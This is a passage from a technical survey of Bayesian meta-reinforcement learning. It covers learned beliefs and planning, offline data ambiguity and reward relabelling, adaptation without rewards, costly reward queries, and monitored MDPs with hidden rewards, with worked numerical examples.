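In the icy field, for example, the exact posterior after one slip gives 0.83 to "ice, goal left" and 0.17 to "dry, goal right". Independent predictions would correctly give 0.83 to ice and 0.83 to left, but multiplying them gives 0.14 each to "ice, goal right" and "dry, goal left", which the exact posterior rules out. This belief has product form, but the slip has still changed the prediction about the goal. So product form in an approximate belief doesn't show that reward evidence and transition evidence have stayed separate.

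Agents trained with task descriptions outperformed agents without privileged information in all four main comparison environments. In a harder task, a rolling robot had to discover which of 704 possible tile sequences was the hidden one. The full description worked best there, but an expert's actions or just an index number for each training task also helped.

### VariBASeD: planning with the learned belief

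VariBAD's decoders are idle once training ends. In February 2026, de Vries, He and colleagues, in *VariBASed*, put similar learned models to work in planning. Before each real action, their agent simulates several possible futures in parallel:

1. It copies the current state and belief many times.
2. For each copy, it draws an action from the policy, predicts the reward and next state, and updates the belief as if the prediction had happened.
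3. It gives more weight to copies with high predicted returns, corrects for errors in the learned belief, and resamples the copies in proportion to their weights.
4. After a few simulated steps, it chooses a real action from the results, which also serve as training targets for the policy.

An earlier extension of variBAD added planning but kept the belief fixed during each simulation, so it could not account for what the agent would learn along the way. VariBASeD accounts for this learning and still uses one latent variable for both rewards and transitions.

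De Vries and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with a hidden goal and on a task where the agent has 20 tries to find the maximum of an unknown function. In the gridworld, searching four steps ahead with 32 copies performed clearly better than searching one step ahead with 8. On the function task, using more copies made performance slightly worse, possibly because the noise from a smaller search encourages exploration. On both tasks, performance soon levelled off and then declined slightly with further training.

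The evidence for an improvement over earlier methods is weak. The only baseline was a version of RL² that failed to learn, perhaps because of poor tuning, and there was no direct comparison with variBAD. Neither task made the agent uncertain about transitions, since moves in the grid always work the same way and the function task has no state changes to learn.

VariBASeD's training objective for the belief also includes a term that favours values of m that would make the agent's own actions likely. De Vries and colleagues include it so that the belief supports the policy's predictions. In exact Bayesian updating this term drops out, so keeping it risks the error from the two-box game, where the agent treated its own choice as evidence.

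## Offline data and missing test-time rewards in meta-reinforcement learning

VariBAD learns to update its belief by acting in the training tasks, and it receives a reward reading at every step of a new task. Either may be impossible in practice. A designer may have only old logs to train on, with rewards in too few places for an agent to learn what a reading implies. A robot may lose its reward readings once it leaves the laboratory, because the tracking system that measured them stays there.

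### Two tasks with one goal each, or one task with two goals

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, adapted variBAD to learn from logs alone. In one of their tasks, a robot has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and receives a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. The logs come from ordinary reinforcement learning agents that each learned to reach one particular goal. The new agent has to search along the semicircle until it finds the goal, a behavior that hardly appears in the logs.

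Suppose we have logs from two agents. One went to the left end and received a reward of 1, and the other went to the right end and also received 1. The logs are equally consistent with two tasks that have one goal each and with a single task that has a goal at both ends. More data from the same two agents would not show which is correct, because neither agent visits the other's goal. Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity.

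The ambiguity undermines variBAD's training because the reward decoder can predict every logged reward by learning that both ends give a reward of 1. The encoder therefore doesn't have to distinguish the tasks.

To state the definition, let Dᵢ(s, a, r, s′) be the distribution of logged steps from task i. The data are ambiguous if, for some pair of different tasks i and j, one candidate MDP M and two policies π and π′ satisfy both of these equations:

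Dᵢ(s, a, r, s′) = P(s, a, r, s′ | M, π)
Dⱼ(s, a, r, s′) = P(s, a, r, s′ | M, π′)

In the example, M is the task with two goals, π goes left, and π′ goes right. Whether the logs are ambiguous depends on which MDPs count as candidates. They would be unambiguous if the designer could rule out tasks with two goals. Dorfman and colleagues did not want to restrict what their neural networks could represent, so they looked for a condition that works for any set of candidates.

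Their condition is that for every pair of tasks i and j, some state-action pair (s, a) meets two requirements:

- Rᵢ(s, a) ≠ Rⱼ(s, a) or Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) ≠ Pⱼ(s′ | s, a), so the two tasks differ there.
- dᵢ(s, a) > 0 and dⱼ(s, a) > 0, where d is the probability that the pair appears in a task's log.

This is sufficient because M would have to match both logs at that pair. If both agents had visited the left end, M's reward there would have to be 1 to fit one log and 0 to fit the other.

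Many standard tasks already meet the condition. When a simulated half-cheetah must run at a target speed, its reward at every step depends on how far its speed is from the target, so tasks with different targets differ almost everywhere. The condition is likely to fail when rewards are rare or transitions differ only in a few places, for example when a robot must insert a peg into a hole whose position varies. An agent that trains online can avoid the problem by visiting the places where the tasks differ.

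### Recomputing rewards on old trajectories

Dorfman and colleagues' general remedy, policy replaying, is to run each logged agent's policy in the other agents' tasks as well. They prove that this makes the data identifiable if, for every pair of tasks, each original agent visited some place where the two tasks differ. But it requires new data, which an offline learner cannot collect.

If tasks differ only in their rewards, the designer can get the same result from the old logs. Reward relabelling takes a trajectory from task i and replaces each reward with the one that task j would have paid:

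r̂ₜ = Rⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)

In the example, the designer copies the first agent's walk to the left end and gives the copy the rewards of the right-goal task, which are all 0 along that walk. The left end now has a reward of 1 in one task's data and 0 in the other's, so no single MDP fits both.

The relabelled trajectory is realistic because the two tasks have the same transition function. An agent that chooses actions from the state alone is equally likely to take a given path in either task. This fails if the transitions differ. The designer cannot tell from a robot's log on dry ground where the robot would have slipped on ice, and a single slip would have changed every later position. The designer could simulate the slips only if they already knew the transition function for ice.

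Relabelling requires the designer to know the reward function of every training task. Dorfman and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since designers usually specify the goal themselves. They also relied on it to collect data for a simulated four-legged "ant". Ordinary training failed when rewards were rare, so they trained the agents that generated the data with a reward based on distance to the goal, then replaced those rewards in the data with the rare ones.

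In the experiments, relabelling helped a lot on tasks where ambiguity was expected. Without it, the agent did poorly on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal and on two semicircle tasks, one with a simple point robot and one with the ant. The agent trained with relabelling learned to search in the first episode and go straight to the goal in the second. It also outperformed posterior sampling, even though PEARL, the posterior-sampling method used for the robots, could train online. Relabelling had little effect when every step gave an informative reward.

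Tasks that differed in their transitions followed the same pattern. Policy replaying mattered when a robot had to find the only opening in a circular room, but not when it had to cope with an unknown wind, which affects every step.

Without relabelling on the semicircle, the agent made the same error as in the two-box game and came to believe that the goal was at the first point it reached. This mistake is easy to learn from the logs, where a trained agent's arrival at a point was good evidence that its goal was there. The new agent does not know where the goal is, so its own arrival at a point is not evidence that the goal is there.

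Relabelling does not make up for logs that cover too little of the environment. The ant's average return was 172 when the logged agents started from many different places, but only 99 when they all started from the same place. Adding a leading offline learning method raised these to 176 and 112.

Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021), in *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used relabelling in online training to get more use out of each trajectory. They assign a trajectory to tasks that it would help the agent identify, even if it earns little reward there. In one example, a robot enters a penalty zone that exists in only one of four tasks. The trajectory's return is −58 in that task and −20 in the others, but it is the most useful one for recognising that task. Their method did best on tasks with rare rewards, where even random relabelling was far better than none. On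 most tasks with frequent rewards, relabelling made little difference.

Wan and colleagues also got good results with a learned reward function in place of the true one. This approach is less promising for ambiguous logs. The left-goal agent's log has no readings from the right end, so a reward model fitted to it would give only guesswork there, where relabelling needs its values.

### Logs that contain only successes

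A second problem is that logs from expert agents can show higher rewards than an agent will get in a new task before it knows what the task is. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game that has ten tasks and ten actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 in one task and 0 in the rest. Each expert takes the right action for its own task, so every action in the logs has a reward of 1. In a new task, an action chosen without knowing the task gets that reward only a tenth of the time.

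An agent trained on these logs expects to earn 10 over ten tries, but the best possible average is 5.5. It was also never trained on a reading of 0, so its learned belief update may respond to one arbitrarily. Relabelling would supply the missing zeros, but Wang and colleagues wanted a method that works when the reward functions are unknown.

Their agent, IDAQ, samples a guess about the task, acts on it for an episode, and updates its belief only if the episode resembles the logs. A high return turned out to be the best test of resemblance, so IDAQ ignores most failures and keeps guessing until a guess earns a high return. This protects a belief update that has never learned to handle failure, but it discards evidence that an exact Bayesian agent would use to rule out one task after each reading of 0.

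On 50 sets of robot-arm tasks, IDAQ averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 is expert performance. FOCAL, the method it builds on, averaged 0.53 when it used every episode. Dorfman and colleagues' method averaged 0.04 without access to the reward functions, which suggests that it depends heavily on relabelling.

### Adapting to new dynamics without reward readings

A robot that stops receiving rewards may still be able to adapt if its goal has not changed. *NoRML* (No-Reward Meta Learning; Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a robot with a drifting sensor or crossed motor wires. The robot can recognise either fault by comparing its actions with what happens next.

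NoRML extends MAML, which trains a policy that can adapt to a new task with one small adjustment of its weights. MAML uses rewards from a few trial runs to decide which actions to make more likely. NoRML replaces those rewards with a learned score A(s, a, s′):

w′ = w + w_offset + α × ∑ A(s, a, s′) × ∇ log π(a | s), summed over the steps of the trial runs

Here w stands for the weights of the policy π, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in w that raises the probability of action a in state s. The offset is the same for every task and lets the robot explore more during its trial runs than afterwards.

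In one experiment, a point on a plane has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but an unknown rotation changes the direction of every move. If the rotation is 90 degrees anticlockwise, an attempt to go right takes the point up, and an attempt to go down takes it right. The learned score is high for the attempt to go down because the point moved towards the goal. After the adjustment, the policy chooses "down" to move right.

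Training still uses real rewards to measure how well each adjusted policy performs, and it changes A to improve those policies. By the end of training, A encodes a fixed goal, so the state changes in a new task only need to provide information about the transitions.

NoRML did about as well as MAML on the point task when rewards measured the distance to the goal, and much better when they indicated only whether the point had arrived. It also adapted a half-cheetah with swapped hip motors after a single trial run, while MAML needed at least five. However, one fixed policy trained on both wirings earned a similar return on the half-cheetah with a less steady gait. On a pole-balancing task with a biased sensor, no fixed policy worked.

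NoRML normally uses 25 trial runs. Ada and Ugur (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to one. Their method, UMCNP, has three steps:

1. A network converts each observed step (s, a, s′) into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the new dynamics.
2. A second network uses this average to predict next states, which lets the method generate 24 imaginary runs.
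3. NoRML's learned score then adjusts the policy using the real run and the imaginary ones.

On the point task, the adjusted policy had an average return of −1.02, about the same as NoRML with 25 real runs (−1.20) and far better than NoRML with one (−11.49). On pole balancing, with only five observed steps, UMCNP averaged 424 out of 500 and NoRML averaged 145. Their scores were closer on a simulated walker, 1,845 for UMCNP and 1,609 for NoRML, with overlapping margins of error.

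The method computes the imaginary runs from the real run and what it learned in training, so they contain no new evidence about the task. They help because a policy adjustment based on one run is very noisy.

### Why the goal has to be fixed or tied to the dynamics

Both methods keep the same reward function in every task. Suppose instead that the point's goal could be at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability, whatever the rotation. Without reward readings, every history would be equally likely under either goal, so any rule for adjusting the policy would produce the same behaviour in both cases. Wherever the point stopped, its average distance from the two possible goals would be at least 1, whereas the distance could be 0 if the goal were known.

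A correlation between rotation and goal would make the goal learnable again, as on the icy field. If every rotation below 180 degrees came with the right-hand goal in training, and every larger rotation with the left-hand goal, a single move would reveal both the rotation and the goal. Training could build this rule into A, although neither paper tests such a case.

### BARL: uncertainty about which answer earns the reward

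When a language model works through a maths problem, the transitions are known, because the state is the problem and the reasoning so far, and each action adds the next piece of text to it. However, it is uncertain which answer will earn the reward.

*Beyond Markovian* treats this as a Bayes-adaptive problem and introduces a training method called BARL. The model writes five solutions to each problem, and their final answers become hypotheses alongside the correct answer. Each hypothesis is an MDP whose reward function treats a different answer as correct. Under that function, the reward for a piece of reasoning, 128 tokens long in the experiments, is how much it raises the model's probability of giving that answer. The model also receives a reward for a correct final answer.

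During training, the weight of hypothesis i after several pieces of reasoning is proportional to:

p(answer i | text so far) × ∏ₜ exp(−β × |rₜ − rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)|)

The first factor is the model's own probability for answer i. The second compares the rewards that hypothesis i predicts with the observed rewards rₜ, which BARL computes from the correct answer. The constant β sets how much a mismatch counts.

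Suppose the model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.4 each. The next piece of reasoning earns a reward of 0.2, and the expected reward was 0.2 under A and −0.3 under B. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.4 and B's falls to 0.4 × exp(−0.5) = 0.24. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. BARL uses these weights to average the value of each action across the hypotheses, and it trains the model to favour actions with high average values. This encourages the model to abandon an answer when the observed rewards don't match those expected under it.

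The model receives no rewards at test time, because computing them requires the correct answer. It has to rely on the text so far and on habits it learned in training. By the usual rule, its own text is not evidence about the reward. Reasoning can still change its probabilities, because the problem determines the answer but the model has not yet worked it out.

This limits how far the paper's main theorem applies to maths problems. The theorem is about a tree with a reward at one unknown endpoint. With 16 endpoints, a policy that ignores past rewards finds the right one with probability 1/16, while a policy that rules out each endpoint after a reading of 0 always finds it eventually. The second policy needs reward readings at test time, which the language model doesn't have.

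In one small experiment, the agent can infer its rewards at test time. It has to produce a target digit three times in a row, and the target is 0 or 1 in training but 2 in the test. An episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so while the episode is still running, the agent can tell that its earlier attempts earned nothing. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and failed on the new digit, while one trained with BARL learned to move on to untried sequences and did well in the test.

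The gains on maths were smaller. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, in per cent. GRPO is a standard method that rewards only the final answer, and the middle method adds the reward for progress without weighing hypotheses:

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

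The comparison with the progress reward comes closest to isolating the effect of the Bayesian part, a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points. Token efficiency improved more. In tests on the smallest model, BARL reached higher accuracy with up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO. The untrained model backtracked more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, so more frequent backtracking did not mean better results.

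### Inferring an unfamiliar reward function from test-time readings

If the reward function is new and unrelated to the dynamics, the agent needs to observe rewards in the new task, but it can still do most of its learning without them. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds on behaviour foundation models, which learn policies for a wide range of possible reward functions before being given any particular one.

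Like GLiBRL, these models predict the reward as a sum of learned features, f(s), weighted by θ. They also learn a policy for each value of θ. In a new task, the agent fits θ to its readings by choosing the value that minimises the total squared error:

∑ᵢ (rᵢ − f(sᵢ) · θ)²

The agent then follows the corresponding policy without further training, which is why the approach is called zero-shot reinforcement learning. It still needs rewards at test time. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has visited only states where they equal (1, 0), with a reward of 0 each time. The weight on the first feature must be 0, but these rewards don't determine the weight on the second. To learn that weight, the agent has to visit states where the second feature is not zero.

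Existing behaviour foundation models failed when the transitions also varied between tasks. The new method, MetaBFM, adds a network that estimates the dynamics from the history. This network is trained to predict actions and states, so it learns about η from transitions, while θ comes from the fit to readings. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the features can depend on the estimated dynamics.

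The designer can have the trained agent explore to find rewards and learn about the dynamics, follow the policy for its fitted θ, or respond directly to rewards as an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent does. On a grid with rare rewards, exploring in the early episodes and using the fitted θ afterwards worked better than using the fitted θ throughout.

Grigsby and colleagues tested this on rewards not used in training. They trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body, always rewarding it for walking forwards, then rewarded it for walking backwards or crouching. An ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent did not follow the new rewards. MetaBFM with a fitted θ kept improving for many more episodes than the two it had trained on. For ordinary walking, however, fitting θ worked noticeably worse than responding directly to rewards.

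The method also depends on having learned the behaviour a task requires. On a robot-arm benchmark, MetaBFM failed on all five types of manipulation task that Grigsby and colleagues had left out of training. In those environments, it did learn to reach hidden targets at places it had visited while exploring.

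## Rewards observed only on request, or never

Observing rewards can be expensive. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. The evaluation doesn't affect whether the patient recovers. If 200 evaluations have shown almost no difference between the treatments, one more may not be worth the money.

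In active reinforcement learning, a reward accrues at every step, but the agent sees it only if it makes a query, which incurs a query cost c. The agent's return is the sum of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus its total query costs. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) examines how much observing a reward is worth in the long run. It assumes that the agent sees a queried reward immediately and can query only the action it is taking now.

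The agent still observes state changes without a penalty, so it can learn about transitions at every step, but it learns about rewards only when it accepts a penalty to see them. Krueger and colleagues point out that learning the transitions first is sometimes best, because the agent can then tell which rewards are worth asking about.

### Two actions and one reading

Suppose exactly one of two actions, left or right, gives a reward of 1 per episode and the other gives 0. The agent takes one action per episode, and it believes with probability 0.6 that left is the rewarded action.

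If the agent never sees a reward, its belief about rewards never changes, so its average loss per episode doesn't fall with time. Always choosing left loses an average of 0.40 per episode. Posterior sampling chooses left in 60% of episodes and right in 40%, so it loses an average of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Now suppose the agent can buy one reading for 1, along with its first action. It chooses left and asks. A reading of 1 confirms that left pays, and a reading of 0 shows that right does. The agent expects to lose 0.40 in the first episode and pays 1 for the reading, a total of 1.40, and then loses nothing more. The table gives total expected losses:

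| Episodes | Posterior sampling, no readings | Always left, no readings | Ask once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.80 | 4.00 | 1.40 |

Asking gives a higher expected return than always choosing left if there are at least four episodes. More generally, if the agent believes with probability p that its favoured action is the better one and has n episodes, it should ask when c < (1 − p)(n − 1). With p = 0.9, the same reading would be worthwhile only with at least 12 episodes.

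The agent has no reason to delay a request here, because a later request carries the same penalty and leaves fewer episodes in which to use the reading. Krueger and colleagues make the same argument for bandit problems generally. If a reading is not worth the penalty now, it won't be worth it in the next round, when the agent will have the same information and less time. The best strategy is therefore to ask for a while and then stop for good. If the penalty is high enough, the agent should never ask and should rely on its prior.

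### Why posterior sampling never asks

Posterior sampling never gives up reward purely to gain information, so it never requests a reading when doing so reduces reward. In the example, the agent samples an MDP in which either left or right is the rewarding action. The rewards in the sampled MDP are known, so its optimal policy is to take the rewarding action without requesting a reading. The posterior therefore stays the same, and the agent keeps losing 0.48 per episode, even if a reading would reduce reward by only a tiny amount and a million episodes remain.

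Optimistic algorithms also plan as if one MDP were known, so they fail for the same reason. Schulze and Evans add that Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run value from experience, learns to avoid queries because an action with a query is always worth c less than the same action without one.

One remedy is to keep posterior sampling for choosing actions and add a separate rule for queries. Krueger and colleagues tried asking the first N times the agent takes each action in each state, choosing N by simulating the agent in MDPs drawn from its posterior. They also tried setting N separately for each state-action pair:

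N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a) / c

VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, E is the number of episodes left, and k is a constant. If knowing a reward exactly would add 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes are left, c = 10 and k = 1, the agent requests that reward twice.

The second rule did better in a corridor that forks only at the end. The agent passes through most of the corridor whatever it does, so the rewards there cannot affect its choices and are not worth requesting. The simulation-based rule did better on a chain with a reward only at the far end. When each request cost 10, never requesting rewards also did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and the prior was optimistic.

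An agent that values readings one at a time can also stop too early. Suppose the readings in the two-action example were correct only 60% of the time. One reading against left would reduce the belief in left from 0.6 to exactly 0.5, which doesn't make switching worthwhile, so a single reading has no value. A second reading against left would reduce the belief to 0.4, and the agent should then switch. The agent has to consider requesting both readings to see the value of the first.

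Paying for readings also makes learning slower in the worst case. The best achievable regret over n rounds grows as n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit problem, but as n^(2/3) with query costs. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants. Regret grows faster because each reading costs c even when two options are nearly equal, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem choosing the worse of two such options loses little reward.

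### Tree search over beliefs and queries

A Bayes-optimal agent would query the reward exactly when the information is worth the query cost. Schulze and Evans show that active reinforcement learning can be written as a Bayes-adaptive MDP with two versions of every action, one with a query and one without. If the agent does not query, it receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number, and its belief about rewards stays the same.

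They then adapted the tree search BAMCP to sample both rewards and transitions, and to branch on a reward reading only when the agent requests one. Each query lowers the simulated return by c, and unqueried rewards still count towards that return.

With enough simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but in practice it queried rewards far too rarely. A query is worthwhile only if the agent later uses the answer. Beyond the edge of the search tree, the simulations followed a simple policy trained only on rewards the agent had actually observed. Without those observations, the policy was poor, so queries looked useless and the agent never made the ones that would have improved it.

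The improved version, BAMCP++, updates this policy using simulated readings during each simulation. It also averages several simulations at a new node before deciding which actions there to search further.

Schulze and Evans first compared BAMCP and BAMCP++ on a bandit problem with up to 40 rounds. One option gave a reward 80% of the time, the other 20%, and each query to see the reward reduced the return by 0.5. BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return from always choosing the better option and making three queries, while BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. But BAMCP++ struggled with short horizons. With 15 rounds, it still underestimated the value of the first query after 100,000 simulations, because in most simulated futures that began with a query, the later choices made poor use of the answer.

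They then tested BAMCP++ on larger problems against two simpler rules. One asks the first N times. The other, which Krueger and colleagues introduced, asks while the possible gain from a better policy exceeds the cost of the readings needed to change the agent's mind. The table gives average returns after query costs:

| Task | BAMCP++ | First N times | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
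| Late fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Choosing queries carefully matters most when there is little time to make up for the reward lost by asking. With 50 episodes, the simple rules had time to make up for indiscriminate queries, while BAMCP++ had to search a much larger tree with the same number of simulations. The random MDPs also favoured BAMCP++ because they were drawn from the prior it used.

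### Monitored MDPs

An agent can't always observe its reward on request. A household robot, for example, might receive feedback only when its owner is home or when it is near a working sensor. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases with two linked processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment has the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or ⊥, which means the reward is unobserved.

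The agent tries to maximise the sum of the environment and monitor rewards, including those it does not see. A monitor state might record whether a camera is on, and a monitor reward might be a penalty for running it. Active reinforcement learning is the special case where the only monitor action is to ask for the environment reward, which always reveals it and carries a penalty of c.

The environment's reward does not depend on the monitor's state, so a spill is just as bad when nobody is home. A reading taken while the owner is watching is therefore evidence about the same θ that applies when the owner is out. The transition parameters η now also cover the monitor.

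Treating ⊥ as a reward of 0 breaks this link. In one example, a round trip between two places earns 2 one way and −10 the other. An agent that asks for readings only on the leg that earns 2 appears to gain 2 per round trip but actually loses 8. Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour on a 3 × 3 grid with penalty cells. Their agent walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and used monitoring, which carried its own penalty, only where the reward was positive.

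Discarding every step with a missing reward also failed. The agent learned to stay monitored at all times, and where a button controlled the monitor, it acted at random when the monitor was off. An agent that kept a running average of the observed rewards for each state and action, and used that average whenever a reward was missing, learned the optimal policy in all three test problems. With noisy rewards, it took up to twice as long as an agent that saw every reward.

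### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

The running average converges to the right answer only if the agent can keep returning to every state, the monitor never reports a false reward, and every reward is observable in some circumstances. Otherwise, several reward functions may fit everything the agent could ever observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, which first appeared in 2025, use these indistinguishable reward functions to define three terms:

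- A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is hopeless, an extreme case of unsolvable, if every policy is optimal for at least one of them.

A problem with a hidden reward can still be solvable under this definition. For example, if the agent passes through a state once per episode whatever it does, the reward there cannot affect which policy is best.

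If we ignore the prior, the problem is hopeless when no rewards are ever visible and any reward function is possible, since all policies are equally good when every reward is the same. With a prior, choosing left in the two-action example without readings still loses less on average than choosing right, even though the agent can never confirm that left is correct.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

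Even in a solvable problem, an agent may fail to collect the readings it needs. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start, a large coin at the far end, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty for pressing it. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are very valuable. It collects the nearer one without pressing the button and does not see its reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps collecting the small coin indefinitely.

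Their method decides when to explore without using reward estimates. At each step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, where N is the number of times it has tried that pair, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, every pair needs about 7 tries by step 1,000 and 14 by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

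To navigate, the agent learns a successor function for each pair, which predicts how often and how soon it will visit that pair. This is like learning from a reward of 1 for each visit, except that the agent can always observe this reward because it can see whether it has made the visit. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if every reward is observable in some circumstances and the agent can get from any state to any other.

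They tested the method on small grids and on RiverSwim with five kinds of monitor, including experts who were available at random and a monitor that required a correct sequence of actions. It was the only one of six methods to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors.

One of these monitors hid half of all positive and negative rewards but never hid a reward of zero. A Bayesian agent that knew this could infer from a missing reading (⊥) that the reward was not zero. A missing reading is uninformative only if its probability is the same whatever the reward was. This condition holds when the agent decides whether to ask, but a monitor can make the probability depend on the reward.

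### Assuming the worst about hidden rewards

Trying everything equally often is wasteful, and it gives the agent no way to handle rewards it can never see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with an algorithm called Monitored MBIE-EB. The agent learns models of the environment and the monitor, and alternates between two kinds of episode.

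In "optimise" episodes, the agent adds an uncertainty bonus to each reward it has observed at least once and assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never observed. The agent aims for the minimax-optimal policy, defined here as the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

This pessimism could stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to observe, so "observe" episodes ignore the size of rewards and aim to see each one for the first time. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the agent uses an upper estimate of its chance of success on the next try:

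1 − exp(−β/n)

With β = 3, the estimate falls from 0.26 after 10 failures to 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that are probably unobservable.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the minimax-optimal one. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward, so it is 20 times larger when the monitor works 5% of the time than when it always works. They also show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable in a simpler bandit setting.

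The algorithm outperformed the 2024 exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. It also learned the minimax-optimal policy on a grid called Bottleneck, where some cells have permanently hidden rewards, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. Giving it a model of the monitor in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30%.

The 2024 method kept entering the hidden cells on Bottleneck because it started with random reward estimates and never received a reading to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also learn to avoid those cells if its initial estimates were pessimistic. The hidden rewards were in fact −10, the lowest possible value, so this test could not measure how much reward a pessimistic agent loses by avoiding hidden cells that are harmless.

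### Generalising from monitored to unmonitored places

Both methods treat the reward for each state and action as a separate unknown. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead train a neural network to predict rewards, so that rewards observed in one place can inform predictions about another. Their agent waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one.

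In one test, the agent could see rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the plants on the right could have entirely different rewards. The agent still watered plants properly in both halves, and its prediction error was almost the same on both sides.

This worked because the network made similar predictions for similar plants, wherever they were. In Bayesian terms, the agent acted on a prior in which rewards on the left and right are correlated, so a reading on one side is evidence about the other. Whether a problem is solvable therefore depends on which reward functions the designer is willing to rule out, as it does with ambiguous logs in offline meta-reinforcement learning.

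The assumption can also be wrong. When the right half also contained cacti, which should not be watered, the agent watered them about as often as ordinary plants. Its average squared error in predicting rewards was more than two billion times larger on the right, where rewards were hidden, than on the left, where they were visible. True rewards only range from −1 to 1, so the ratio must be this large mostly because predictions on the left were nearly perfect.

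To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their training procedure repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy's average return under the k that give it the lowest returns. They tested this in a room where the agent could learn about plants and cacti on the left but also encountered unfamiliar plants on the right.

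An agent with a single reward network watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left. The cautious policies watered that type about 80% less and ordinary plants more. Using the worst 5 of 10 networks reduced watering of the unfamiliar type almost as much as using the worst 1 of 10. The comparison was with a single network, so some of the improvement may come from combining many networks rather than from caution.

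### Worst case or prior mean

When a reward is permanently hidden, an agent can assume the worst or use the average under its belief. The average is the Bayes-optimal choice if the prior is right. In the two-action example without readings, it leads to always choosing left. Setting every hidden reward to its lowest value gives no guidance there, because both actions get 0. Minimising the largest possible expected loss, given that exactly one action pays, leads to a coin toss:

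| Policy | Loss if left pays | Loss if right pays | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The coin toss limits the loss to 0.5 whichever action pays, but it makes no use of the evidence behind the 0.6.

The two approaches differ more when one outcome is very bad. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate their rule with a choice between gold bars and a hidden outcome that is either a treasure chest or a snake. With the rewards from Bottleneck, the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the hidden option only if the probability of the chest is above about 92%. A worst-case agent never takes it, so when that probability is 99%, it earns on average 0.79 less per episode than the agent that maximises expected reward.

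The expected value already counts the snake as a loss of 10, so the severity of a bad outcome is not enough to justify assuming the worst. Assuming the worst is better justified when the agent has little reason to trust its probabilities. Using the prior mean is reasonable if the 99% comes from thousands of similar tasks, but caution is easier to defend if it comes from a network's guess about an unfamiliar plant, especially when the harm would be irreversible and a safe alternative exists.

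Repeating the task doesn't reduce the risk. The hidden option is the same in every episode, so an agent that is wrong about the snake meets it every time and never gets a reading that would correct it. Losses average out only across many tasks with different hidden rewards.

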